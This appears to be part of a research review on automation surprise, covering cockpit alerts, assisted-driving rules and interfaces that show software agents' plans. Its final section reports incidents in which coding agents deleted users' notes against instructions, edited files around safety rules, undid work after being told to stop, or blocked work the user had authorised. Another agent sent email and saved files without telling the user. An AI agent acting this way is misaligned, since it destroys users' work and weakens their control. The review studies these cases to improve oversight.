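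Whatever display is used, the heuristics also require that people have enough time to monitor the automation and step in, and that they can do the task without relying on it fully. Otherwise, Jalaeian and colleagues write, an organisation will hold them responsible for actions they could not have controlled. A timeline might free some time for this, but under the law of stretched systems the organisation may use it up by assigning them another machine.

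## Drawing attention to a change without overloading people

Even an accurate forecast fails if the supervisor doesn't look at it while there is time to act. When NASA tested a predicted flight path with airline crews, many pilots forgot about the prediction once they got busy.

Overloading people is hard to avoid because trouble brings extra work, which Woods and Sarter describe as the escalation principle. Suppose ice is building up on one wing. The autopilot is working harder, so the crew have more reason than usual to watch it. But they are also asking air traffic control for a lower altitude, running a checklist and watching their speed, and each new altitude brings more mode changes. Any effort needed to use the automation, such as finding a page or decoding a label, comes when the crew are busiest. Wiener called automation with this flaw "clumsy automation".

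Signals that are impossible to ignore interrupt other work, so making every signal that way would not solve the problem. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* gives three criteria Woods proposed for a better signal. People should be able to notice it while they keep working, learn from it roughly what has happened and how much it matters, and judge it without looking straight at it. They can then decide whether to stop what they are doing.

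### Alarms and graded signals

When designers add an alarm, they decide in advance that a change should interrupt whatever people are doing. This suits a fire or an imminent stall, which nearly always justifies dropping everything else, but it doesn't suit most mode changes.

Norman criticised the usual design, in which each instrument has a single threshold and sounds a buzzer or flashes a message when a reading crosses it. Each alarm is unreliable on its own, and the number of alarms grows as designers add instruments. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to context. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner in hospital, whose healthy resting heart rate can be low enough to set off the alarm for hours.

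Woods and Sarter wanted feedback to increase in stages when the automation is having trouble with a task, when it is taking extreme action or nearing its limits, and when two agents are competing for the same control surface, as the pilot and autopilot were at Nagoya. They thought a sound for every trim movement might well be too much, because an autopilot trims all the time in normal flight. The Japanese commission's proposed alert for excessive stabiliser movement is therefore closer to what they wanted than the NTSB's alert for any movement.

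### An autopilot running out of roll control

An example with invented figures shows what the stages are worth. An autopilot is holding the wings level against a growing imbalance. At the start it is using 10% of its roll authority, the most it can do to stop the aircraft from rolling. If its use grows at a steady rate, the warning time is:

**Warning time = (100% − level at which the signal appears) ÷ rate of growth**

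Use grows by 5 percentage points a minute in the slow case, such as a build-up of ice, and by 60 points a minute in the fast case, such as an engine losing power.

| Signal | Warning time, slow case | Warning time, fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at 40% | 12 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Notice at 60% | 8 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Notice at 80% | 4 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Single alarm at 90% | 2 minutes | 10 seconds |

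Two minutes may be enough to prepare to take over, but probably not to find the cause as well. Ten seconds is barely enough to get both hands on the controls. In both cases, the notice at 40% gives six times as much warning as the alarm. In the slow case, it may come so early that the crew put it aside and forget it, but the later notices would then remind them.

The same percentage leaves very different amounts of time at the two rates, so a designer might prefer to signal when the autopilot has a certain time left. A signal set for five minutes would appear at 75% in the slow case. In the fast case it would appear as soon as the software had measured the growth, because the autopilot has only 90 seconds left even at the start.

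The drawback is that the software has to assume the growth will continue at the same rate. On the China Airlines 747, the autopilot went from about a third of its limit to nearly nine-tenths in 40 seconds. A straight-line forecast made then would have predicted that the autopilot had nine seconds left, but it lasted 33.

### What early warnings cost

Early signals are more often false than late ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a real imbalance develops on one flight in 2,000. Turbulence briefly pushes the autopilot's use above 40% on one flight in 20, and above 90% on one flight in 1,000. Over 2,000 flights, the notice at 40% would appear on 101 flights and the alarm at 90% would go off on three. In each case, only one of those flights would have a real imbalance.

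Crews would soon learn to ignore a loud warning that is wrong 99% of the time. But a small bar that grows longer on the display does almost no harm when it is wrong, so the early stages of a warning can be quiet and only the late ones need to be loud. Sarter describes a related idea, the likelihood alarm, which indicates whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. When people are very busy, a likelihood alarm is better than an on/off alarm at helping them decide whether to interrupt their work.

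The designer could also keep gusts from triggering signals by delaying each signal until the autopilot's use has stayed above the threshold for 30 seconds. This hardly matters in the slow case, where the notice at 40% would still come 11 and a half minutes before the limit. In the fast case it would halve the warning to 30 seconds, and the alarm at 90% would come 20 seconds after the autopilot had reached its limit.

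Even a correct message can do harm at the wrong moment. Woods and Sarter warn about voice alerts that sound in the wrong situations, and about a constant trim warning that goes off while the crew are dealing with something more serious. They imagine the crew's reaction as "silence that thing!" Jalaeian and colleagues add that one signal can mask another. They recommend spreading signals across different senses, giving each one a distinctive quality, and making related signals resemble each other.

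A false forecast can also do harm because people may act on it. A crew who believe that the autopilot is about to disconnect may turn it off early and fly manually in bad weather when they didn't need to. Sometimes a forecast is reasonable when the software makes it but turns out wrong because the aircraft flies out of the icing. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest showing the past data behind a projection and how the projection has changed. A crew could then see that the estimated time left had gone from five minutes to 20, which is more informative than a warning that disappears.

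### Peripheral vision and vibration

The quiet signals described so far are visual, which brings back the original difficulty. People have to look directly at text labels, one after another. Sarter argued that cockpits depended too much on this kind of feedback and tested two alternatives in a desktop simulator of a glass cockpit.

The participants in both experiments were flight instructors. While flying, they had to report mode changes they had not commanded, along with other events such as nearby traffic. Their flying task ranged from nothing, with the autopilot on, to managing the automation, which was the hardest.

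In an experiment that Mark Nikolic and Sarter published in 2001, one group of pilots had the standard mode annunciator, another had a more conspicuous version, and a third had a strip of coloured light across the bottom of both monitors. Both new displays were meant to catch the pilots' peripheral vision. They significantly improved detection of the mode changes, and the pilots did no worse at following the flight path or spotting traffic.

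Aaron Sklar and Sarter tested vibration in a study published in 1999, and Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives the main results. The researchers divided the 21 instructors, who averaged just over 600 flying hours, equally into three groups. One had only visual cues, one had only a small vibrating device on the wrist, and one had both. Pilots with visual cues alone noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. In one case the pilots with vibration responded in about two seconds instead of five, and for most other events they were about one second faster. As in the first experiment, the new cue did not affect the other tasks.

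Sarter reports that vibration helped most when pilots were managing the automation. This is encouraging because the escalation principle implies that a cue is most useful if it works when people are busy. Pilots with the peripheral displays still missed a considerable number of changes. A follow-up experiment by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter suggested that this was partly because a new light is much harder to notice against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have. Stress can also narrow people's field of view, though this seems to affect pilots less than people who haven't practised dividing their attention among displays.

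Pilots sometimes missed vibration cues on an arm they were using to move the controls, and the aircraft's own vibrations could interfere with the cues.

Both kinds of cue could also indicate which of two types of mode change had occurred. The lights used a different colour for each type, and the vibrations came on the inner or outer wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with the lights and seven of 168, or about 4%, with vibration. But Boeing researchers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner, so distinguishing two types falls far short of a full description. A vibration can prompt a pilot to look at the label, but the pilot still has to understand it, and nine of the pilots in the 747 study looked at the important label and did nothing.

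Hameed, Ferris and colleagues extended the idea in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, a study with 30 participants. Their cues indicated what kind of task was waiting, how important it was and how long it would take. This information is closer to what a supervisor needs to decide whether to interrupt another task, but it also gives them more to learn and remember.

### Noticing what one has been told to look for

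The 83% detection rate for visual cues is surprisingly high, given the Boeing researchers' figure of 30–40% of mode changes going undetected. The instructors may have done better partly because their task in the experiment included reporting mode changes.

*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* supports this explanation. It combined 35 studies of how well pilots in realistic simulators detected rare events, such as another aircraft on the runway. It found that whether pilots expected an event and where it appeared both had large effects on how often they missed it.

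It's hard to say which way this biases the results for vibration. In airline service, pilots who aren't expecting a change would miss more labels, so a wrist vibration could help more. But they might also feel the vibration and not remember what it meant. The groups had only seven pilots each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, although the difference in detection was statistically significant.

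After noticing a signal, people still have to deal with it. Sarter cites an experiment by McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people. When interrupted immediately, people did the new task promptly but made more errors on the task they had been doing. When they could choose when to respond, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked leaving the interruption too long. Flying is a continuous task, so this favours letting the crew choose when to respond to an early notice about roll authority, but they can't be given that choice once the autopilot has only ten seconds left.

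### Whether more visibility helps people notice bad inputs

All these signals work only if the software detects something to report. Software working from bad data may miss the problem, and people then have to notice it from whatever they can see of the automation's workings. Showing them more of those workings seems natural.

Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Information Quality and Automation Visibility in Information Automation*, tested this with air transport pilots. The pilots used software that Iowa State University describes as an aid for deciding when to divert a flight and which airport to use. It also showed how a diversion would affect later flights, crews and passengers. The researchers varied the quality of the software's information and how much of its processing the pilots could see.

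The pilots had trouble detecting poor information even at the highest level of visibility, and those who did not compensate for it tended to trust the software too much. When information was missing and their workload was high, they chose the plan at the top of the list, although it was not the best.

*Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation* (Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues, 2017), a journal article, reports the same findings. The two papers appear to describe one experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The later paper adds that designers should weigh extra information against the time and attention pilots need to process it.

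The result suggests that showing people more does not ensure they will catch errors. The busy pilots had the least time to inspect the software's processing, and missing information is especially easy to overlook because there is nothing to see. Pilots in the 737 trainer had the same trouble when the glideslope indication disappeared. A direct signal might work better, such as a mark beside the top plan showing that it lacks a current weather report. Software can easily detect a missing or old report, but a wrong value that looks plausible is harder to detect because the software needs a second source to compare it with.

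The experiment tested one decision aid, and the pilots were choosing a plan rather than watching for a change in one they had already approved, so it does not show that visibility is useless.

### How noticeable, when and how much

Woods and Sarter leave designers to decide how noticeable each signal should be compared with everything else that might be happening. Designers must also decide when to give the signal, considering what else the crew have to do, and how much information to include and in how much detail.

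For the autopilot that is running out of roll authority, a designer might start with a silent bar that appears when 40% of the authority is in use and grows from there. At 60%, a short message could give the direction of the correction and show that it is increasing. At 80%, or earlier if the growth is fast, a vibration could direct the pilot to a message giving the time left and the likely cause. Woods and Sarter wanted designers to build prototypes of such schemes and adjust them using data on how crews performed with the other alarms and displays present, because a signal that works alone may go unnoticed among others.

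The designer also has to decide which changes to signal. Sarter's experiments used changes that pilots had not commanded. In the MD-88 simulator, a vibration for uncommanded changes would have signaled the start of the altitude capture, a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. It would not have signaled the change that mattered, the cancellation of the level-off, because the captain's own input caused it.

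Signalling every change would cover that case, but at the rate on the simulated Amsterdam–London flights, a pilot who made 200 flights a year would feel about 2,850 vibrations for the automation's own changes alone. The pilot would probably already expect nearly all of those changes.

The experiments cannot show whether pilots would still pay attention to the vibration cues after a year of using them. They might stop noticing the vibration, or feel it but stop looking at the label. They might also come to depend on the vibration. Sarter notes that people detect a signal faster when it arrives through the sense they expect, and are worse at detecting one that arrives through another. A pilot who has learned to wait for a vibration could therefore be slower to notice a change that appears only on the screen, for example when the vibrating device has failed.

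*Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) compared the Boeing 737-500 with the 787 and the Airbus A320 with the A350, and found that the newer aircraft gave pilots more information, most of it visual. There was little empirical data on how this affected pilots' performance. To find out whether a new cue stays effective, an airline would have to use it in regular service and compare crews' responses in the first month with their responses a year later.

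## Announcing manoeuvres in automated cars

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while a driver supervises. Regulators call this equipment a driver control assistance system. It is Level 2 on the car industry's scale of driving automation, so the driver must keep watching and remains responsible for what the car does. From Level 3 upwards, the automation can drive without supervision under set conditions.

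A driver using Level 2 automation must monitor it as a pilot monitors an autopilot, but has much less time to respond. At 130 km/h, a driver who gets three seconds' notice of a lane change has about 108 metres to understand it, check the traffic and reject it if necessary.

Drivers also have little preparation for supervising automation. Mütze (2024) points out in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that driving lessons do not teach it. Mütze cites a study in which drivers with experience of these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the assistance was on as when they were driving manually. Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group that wanted regulators to prohibit Level 2 cars from initiating lane changes until scientists agreed that this was safe.

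### Three kinds of notice

A car can surprise its driver by starting a lane change that the driver did not ask for, much like an indirect mode change in an aircraft. It can also stop assisting when the driver was counting on it, or fail to react to something in the road. Different notices help with each of these surprises.

| Notice | Example | Surprise it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| What the car has detected | "Obstacle ahead" | The car brakes for something the driver has not seen |
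| What it will do next | "Moving to the left lane" | The car starts to move sideways without the driver expecting it |
| When the driver must take over | "Put your hands on the wheel" | Steering assistance stops in the middle of a bend |

A notice about what the car has detected can't always replace one about what it will do, or vice versa. "Obstacle ahead" leaves open whether the car will brake, steer around the obstacle or hand over control to the driver. A driver who hears "Moving to the left lane" still doesn't know whether the car has detected the motorcycle coming up behind.

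A display of the vehicles the car has detected could help with that, because if a motorcycle were missing from it, the driver could tell that the car hadn't detected it. But the driver would have to notice the absence, which pilots found hard when the glideslope indication disappeared.

Like cockpit alerts, announcements in cars depend on the software detecting something to report. Mütze quotes the NTSB's findings on a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which Tesla's Autopilot steered a car into the area between a motorway and a ramp because of the system's limitations. The driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game, did not respond. Announcing planned manoeuvres would probably not have helped, since the software does not seem to have planned to leave the lane. A takeover notice could have helped only if the system had detected that it was reaching a limit.

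### Telling drivers what the car is doing, or why

In an early experiment, *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared different messages with silence. Sixty-four Stanford students, aged 18 to 27 and with an average of about five years' driving experience, drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The drive took about half an hour. The students steered throughout, while the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian stepping into the road.

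Each student drove with one of four designs. In three of them, a voice gave about a second's notice of the braking:

- **What the car was doing:** "Car is braking."
- **Why:** "Obstacle ahead."
- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."
- **Neither:** the car braked without a message.

Students who heard only what the car was doing ("Car is braking") drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing only the reason made no difference to how well people drove, compared with hearing neither.

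Drivers felt most comfortable when the message gave only the reason. With the combined message, they drove most safely but felt most anxious, annoyed or frustrated. Messages that gave a reason also led people to rate the car more highly for qualities such as helpfulness and reliability.

Koo and colleagues suggested that the message "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering, which was still their job. Koo and colleagues also thought the longer message might be too much to take in at once. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

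The driving result is also fairly fragile. Of the six driving measures, which included collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, only the road-edge count showed a significant effect. A difference that strong would appear by chance in about one test in 100, so the chance of getting at least one in six independent tests is about 6%.

Applying the result to newer cars raises another problem. Braking was the only thing this car did by itself, so drivers could also tell from "Obstacle ahead" what it was about to do. In a car that can brake or change lanes, drivers given the same message would not know which to expect.

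### Does an announcement help drivers intervene?

The Stanford experiment measured how well people steered while the car correctly braked for a hazard. To find out whether announcements help people intervene, researchers would have to make the car announce a manoeuvre it shouldn't make, such as moving into an occupied lane, and count how many drivers stop it in time.

Other research has focused on trust. DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* describes work at the University of Michigan on cars that explain their actions. If an accident has blocked the road ahead, for example, a car could explain its change of route to the passenger before or after making it. The researchers found that explanations increased trust only when they came before the action.

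More trust may make people worse supervisors. A simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), found that drivers who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring. Mütze quotes the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which warned that drivers who trust partial automation too much may see a hazard developing and still not intervene, because they believe the car can deal with it.

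Together, these findings suggest that announcements could raise drivers' trust, and that drivers who trust the car more might monitor it less and miss an important announcement. Neither the Michigan research nor the 2026 study shows this whole sequence, though. People who trust automation because it keeps them informed may behave differently from people who trust it for other reasons.

Some of the extra trust could also be useful. A driver startled by a safe lane change might grab the wheel and swerve, and an announcement could prevent that. There is stronger evidence that advance explanations make people more comfortable with automation than that they help people catch its mistakes.

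### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

Regulators have had little evidence of this kind to help them decide how much notice to require. The main international rules for Level 2 cars come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). They apply in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024, defined a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Its rules on announcing manoeuvres therefore covered lane changes and turns but not braking. The car had to give at least three seconds' notice, "where possible", of a relevant manoeuvre that the system started itself.

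That requirement had little to apply to, because the detailed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres were still blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a later supplement removed the original version's references to these manoeuvres to avoid misinterpretation. It presumably removed the three-second provision too.

The detailed rules are in the 01 series of amendments, which became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). They allow the system to start a manoeuvre only on motorways and their slip roads, and only while the car is enforcing the rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

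The clause on advance notice no longer specifies a number of seconds. The system must aim to tell the driver about a manoeuvre early enough for them to understand it and the traffic, taking into account how complex the manoeuvre is and how many other road users are nearby. It can give less notice if a collision is imminent or if the message would conflict with information about a manoeuvre already under way.

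"Aim to" is weaker than it may look. In this regulation, it marks a requirement that the system should generally meet but may not always be able to. Several related requirements are firmer:

- The car must show the planned manoeuvre visually, and a flashing turn signal does not count.
- It must announce the start of a lane change with a sound or vibration as well, unless it has determined that the driver saw the visual message.
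- Its design must give the driver enough time to reject the manoeuvre easily or take back control.
- It must not start if it has told the driver to look at the road within the previous seven seconds.
- Before it starts, it must have detected the driver looking in the directions that the manoeuvre requires.

The second requirement matters because drivers with their hands on the wheel can look away from the road for up to five seconds before the car has to prompt them, so a purely visual message three seconds before a lane change could go unseen. The last requirement is the most useful of the five for supervision, because it makes the manoeuvre depend on the driver checking the traffic. But a camera can only detect where the driver is looking, and UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring system cannot directly detect whether the driver is paying attention to the task.

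The fixed three-second minimum could have encouraged manufacturers to give too little notice, so dropping it has advantages. A driver who needs one second to understand a message, one and a half to check the mirror and blind spot, and one to reject the manoeuvre would need three and a half seconds, and more in heavy traffic. However, "early enough" is harder to check. Manufacturers must explain their timing to the authority that approves the car, but two approved cars could still give quite different amounts of notice, and someone who drives both would have to learn the timing of each.

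A driver who wrongly expects the car to ask before starting a manoeuvre may not realise that an announcement needs a prompt response. The amended rules also help prevent this mode error. If a car can start manoeuvres by itself, it must show whether it may do so in its current mode or will wait for the driver to request or confirm them.

On motorways, at up to 130 km/h, a car may let drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road. If it detects that it is approaching a system limit where drivers need to hold the wheel again, it must alert them at least five seconds beforehand, which is about 180 metres at that speed. If it does not detect the limit that early, it must generally tell the driver to take over steering immediately. It can ask the driver to hold the wheel instead if it will keep helping with the steering after they do.

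GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that UN delegates adopted a further set of amendments to these rules, the 02 series, in June 2026. Governments have six months after notification to block such changes (European Commission, 2025), and the new series was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it would allow the system to start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on every type of road, including in towns.

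The expansion worried some governments. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway thought the changes might bring Level 2 systems too close to fully automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the rules replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The chair of the wider working party said it would welcome safety data from any delegation. These replies did not establish whether drivers intervene successfully under the rules already in force.

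### When the car changes its mind

A lane change that was right when the car announced it can be wrong three seconds later. Under the amended regulation, the system has to check just before starting that the lane is clear, that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and that the driver has looked. If any of these checks fails, the system must not start the manoeuvre, so cancelling some announced manoeuvres is a normal part of a safe design.

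Announcements can still cause surprises. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry and announces that it will move left. The driver looks over a shoulder to check the lane. A motorcycle closes the gap, so the car stays where it is and brakes behind the lorry. The driver was expecting to overtake at a steady speed and may be looking away from the lorry when the braking starts.

Sometimes the driver causes the cancellation without knowing it. If the camera does not detect the driver's glance at the mirror, so the car stays in its lane, the driver may conclude that the lane-change feature is broken.

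The original regulation required a visual signal and a sound or vibration when the system suppressed a lane change. The amended version requires the car to tell the driver the status of a manoeuvre under way, for example that it has been cancelled. It is less clear that this requirement covers a manoeuvre the car announces but drops before starting.

The earlier a car announces a manoeuvre, the more likely it is to have to cancel it. Suppose, with invented figures, that traffic has a 5% chance of closing the gap in each second after a car announces a lane change. The car would cancel 14% of its announced lane changes if it gave three seconds' notice and 34% if it gave eight. Drivers who keep hearing about lane changes that never happen may start to ignore the announcements, as people do with other nuisance alerts.

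Koo and colleagues did not study cancellations, and their car's messages gave only a second's notice. Researchers could cancel some announced lane changes at random, measure how quickly drivers noticed that the car was braking instead, and check whether those drivers responded more slowly to the next announcement. They could also compare "Lane change cancelled" with "Staying in lane, braking", which also tells drivers what the car is doing instead.

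## Showing the plans of software agents

An automated car has only a few manoeuvres to announce. An AI agent working on a computer can do far more, because it is a language model with access to tools, which are programs that let it search files, run commands, edit documents or send messages. Between a request and a result, it works in a loop:

1. It plans some steps towards the goal.
2. It calls a tool to carry out the next step.
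3. It reads the result, such as a list of files or an error message.
4. It revises the plan if necessary and carries on until it judges that the task is finished.

Any part of this loop can surprise the user. The agent may interpret the request more broadly than the user intended, use a tool the user didn't know it had, or respond to an error by changing its plan without telling the user.

Nobody can list everything a software agent might do, whereas a cockpit has a fixed set of modes and its manufacturer could print every rule for changing between them. An agent with a command line can combine tools in ways its developers never saw, and it may take different steps for the same request on another day. Learning what usually happens next therefore helps an agent's user less than it helps a pilot, which is another reason to give users more feedback when machines are more autonomous.

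A software agent can usually wait an hour before deleting a file, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the pilot reads a display. Designers can therefore make the agent ask the user before acting, which would be impractical for most of an autopilot's mode changes.

### Thirty incidents with coding agents

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied problems that users reported publicly with three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. A search found 1,161 candidate reports. Yan used those that looked most informative to reconstruct 30 episodes in which the agent's actions or controls differed from what the user expected.

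In 16 episodes, the user noticed only after the damage had occurred. In nine they noticed during the action, and in five afterwards but before it had further effects. Nobody noticed beforehand, but this result is weaker than it looks because Yan included only episodes with real consequences. A user who spotted a mistake in the agent's plan and stopped it in time would have had little to report, and the study would probably have left the report out.

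In 17 episodes, the user relied on a control that worked as its developers had built it, but the user could not see what it covered. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. The agent loaded these rules only when it opened a file with one tool, so they had no effect when it edited files through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). One such edit corrupted a file, and the corruption had reached the backups by the time the user noticed it days later.

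The other episodes had three kinds of cause:

- In five, the user treated a written instruction as if software enforced it. One person asked Gemini CLI to leave recent notes alone and show what it would delete first, but it deleted thousands of current notes. The instruction had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that it was possible to misread it.
- In five, the user did not know that the agent or tool could do something. For example, one user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes.
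- In three, the user understood a control correctly and it failed.

Some of these agents also had settings that caused trouble much as cockpit modes do. A "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off one user's permission rules for three days, while the tool's diagnostic check reported no problem. The software could also surprise users by not acting. In three episodes, it blocked something the user had clearly authorised and gave them no way to proceed. One Codex user had chosen full access and told the agent never to ask for approval, but a hidden setting still stopped it from deleting files.

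Stopping an agent did not always help. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. It stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. Users fully contained the problem in six of the 30 episodes and partly contained it in eight.

Yan coded all the episodes alone and favoured well-documented cases, so these numbers don't measure how often agents surprise people. But the episodes are evidence that experienced developers, many with access to logs and source code, could misjudge what their controls would prevent.

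### Emails and files that students did not expect

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched less experienced users in a controlled setting. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account.

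OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. Students also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a five-point scale. The email task averaged 4.65, while the other four tasks averaged between 2.40 and 2.85. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify before submitting anything.

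The email is a debatable example of a coordination surprise, because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which the user understands what the agent did and accepts that it did it well, but wishes it had asked first. They distinguish this from automation surprise, but a student who expected the agent to pause was also surprised in the ordinary sense.

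In the schedule task, OpenClaw answered the request but also saved a file in the student's folder without mentioning it, which surprised eight of the 20 students. The file was harmless and the schedule was useful, so a short notice would probably have been enough.

### Older automation in software operations

Companies that run large online services were using automation long before language models, for example to spread traffic among servers or restart failed programs. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) examined how this automation behaves when something goes wrong. A keyword search of the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports on software incidents, produced 459 reports, which Nash narrowed to 189. Nash then coded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it.

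People had to intervene to resolve 75% of these incidents. The VOID (2024) also describes automation that made incidents worse. In a "retry storm", for example, programs keep repeating failed requests and overload the service they are trying to reach. Automation could also interfere with access to the logs people needed to understand the problem.

The 75% figure is probably too high for automation failures in general, since companies have little reason to publish reports about faults their software fixed on its own. The analysis also didn't measure whether anyone was surprised. It is relevant to agents mainly because the problems left for people were typically more complex than those the automation could handle, so the people stepping in needed good information about what the automation had done and was still doing.

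### Five ways to keep the user informed

Agent interfaces can give feedback at different points in a task.

| Form of feedback | When the user sees it | What it shows about future actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Before the run | Every step the agent currently intends to take | It goes out of date when the agent meets something unexpected |
| Step-by-step approval | Before each action | The next action | Frequent requests encourage people to approve without reading |
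| Live activity view | During the run | Often little beyond the current step | The user has to be watching |
| Notice of a revised plan | When the plan changes | The new steps, and ideally the reason for them | The software has to recognise that the plan has changed |
| Record afterwards | After the run | Nothing, unless the agent will resume the task | The damage may already have happened |

An editable plan previews the agent's work and also provides directability, because the user can correct a step before the agent starts. An approval request gives less context but applies to the agent's next action. A notice of a revised plan covers cases where the agent has switched from the plan the user approved to another.

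Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. Common design patterns included visible plans and actions, controls for interrupting the agent or taking over, and rules that let users choose which actions need approval.

A record can help prevent a second surprise, though it comes too late to prevent the first. In one of Yan's cases, a Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown and completed the work. Later, after two restarts, the newer conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it because the agent might have repeated work that had real effects. Yan recommends showing what a resumed task will replay before offering to continue.

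### Plover: repairing a plan during the run

Plover is an agent that operates a computer through its ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, designed it to keep the plan visible and editable throughout a task. The plan has two parts:

**Plan = completed steps + pending steps**

A revision in Plover can change only the pending steps, so the user doesn't lose finished work or have to reread the entire plan. The user can edit a step, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot to point out the right button. Plover then shows the proposed plan beside the current one, marks the differences, and waits for the user to approve it.

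Plover can also propose a revision by itself when it gets stuck. To detect this, it looks for repeated actions that leave the screen almost unchanged. It requires both signs because a repeated action might be a reasonable retry, and an unchanged screen might only mean that a program is loading.

Six people tried an early prototype, which helped shape the design. For the main test, the researchers chose 38 computer tasks involving web browsers, documents and spreadsheets, all of which Claude 4.5 Sonnet had previously failed. Plover worked on them alone and did not fully complete 26. The paper's first author then supervised new attempts at those 26 and intervened about twice per task. Of these attempts, 17 succeeded completely and six others did better than Plover had alone.

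Some of the improvement may have come from trying again. Plover had completed 12 of the 38 tasks without help, even though another system had previously failed them all. If a second attempt without help succeeded at the same rate, it would complete about eight of the remaining 26, and probably fewer because both systems had already failed them. The 17 successes suggest that the interventions helped, but rerunning the 26 tasks without them would have been a better comparison.

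The supervisor was also an expert who knew the system, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary user would notice the problem or choose the right correction. Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on what this kind of repair can achieve.

### PISTA: pausing between changes to a spreadsheet

PISTA works in Microsoft Excel. It first shows an overview of its planned actions and an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values. It pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can see the formula, the cells involved and an explanation, and can ask questions or request a correction. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA creates a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison.

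Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested PISTA with 16 people in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Each person completed one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The five-part tasks involved writing formulas and cleaning data.

People completed about half of the parts with either version (53% with PISTA and 50% without). They found slightly more problems with PISTA, 2.12 per session compared with 1.75, but the paper does not report this difference as statistically significant. PISTA most clearly helped people understand the agent. When the researchers asked what the agent had done and why, people's explanations contained an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without.

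Most participants also trusted PISTA more, which may have had a drawback. One said that this trust meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Less checking saves time if the agent is right, but the similar success rates are not evidence that PISTA's results could safely be checked less.

### AgentGUI: finding out what happened

AgentGUI displays several long-running agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see the agent's activity, files and commands, and can interrupt the agent with a message.

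In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to look up information about finished runs, such as how long an agent had spent on part of a task or which files it had produced. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard.

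The researchers also tested an automated manager, another language model that checks an agent's work and prompts it to continue if something is missing. With one small model, a single check raised the task completion rate from 44% to 78% over 50 runs. No person supervised those runs, and the paper leaves live steering by people for future research.

### None of these tests measured anticipation

The AgentGUI study measured how well people understood past actions. PISTA's measure of understanding was also about the past, although its users saw a plan beforehand and could redirect the agent between steps. The Plover test measured whether an expert could rescue a failing task. None of the three tested whether users could predict the agent's next action.

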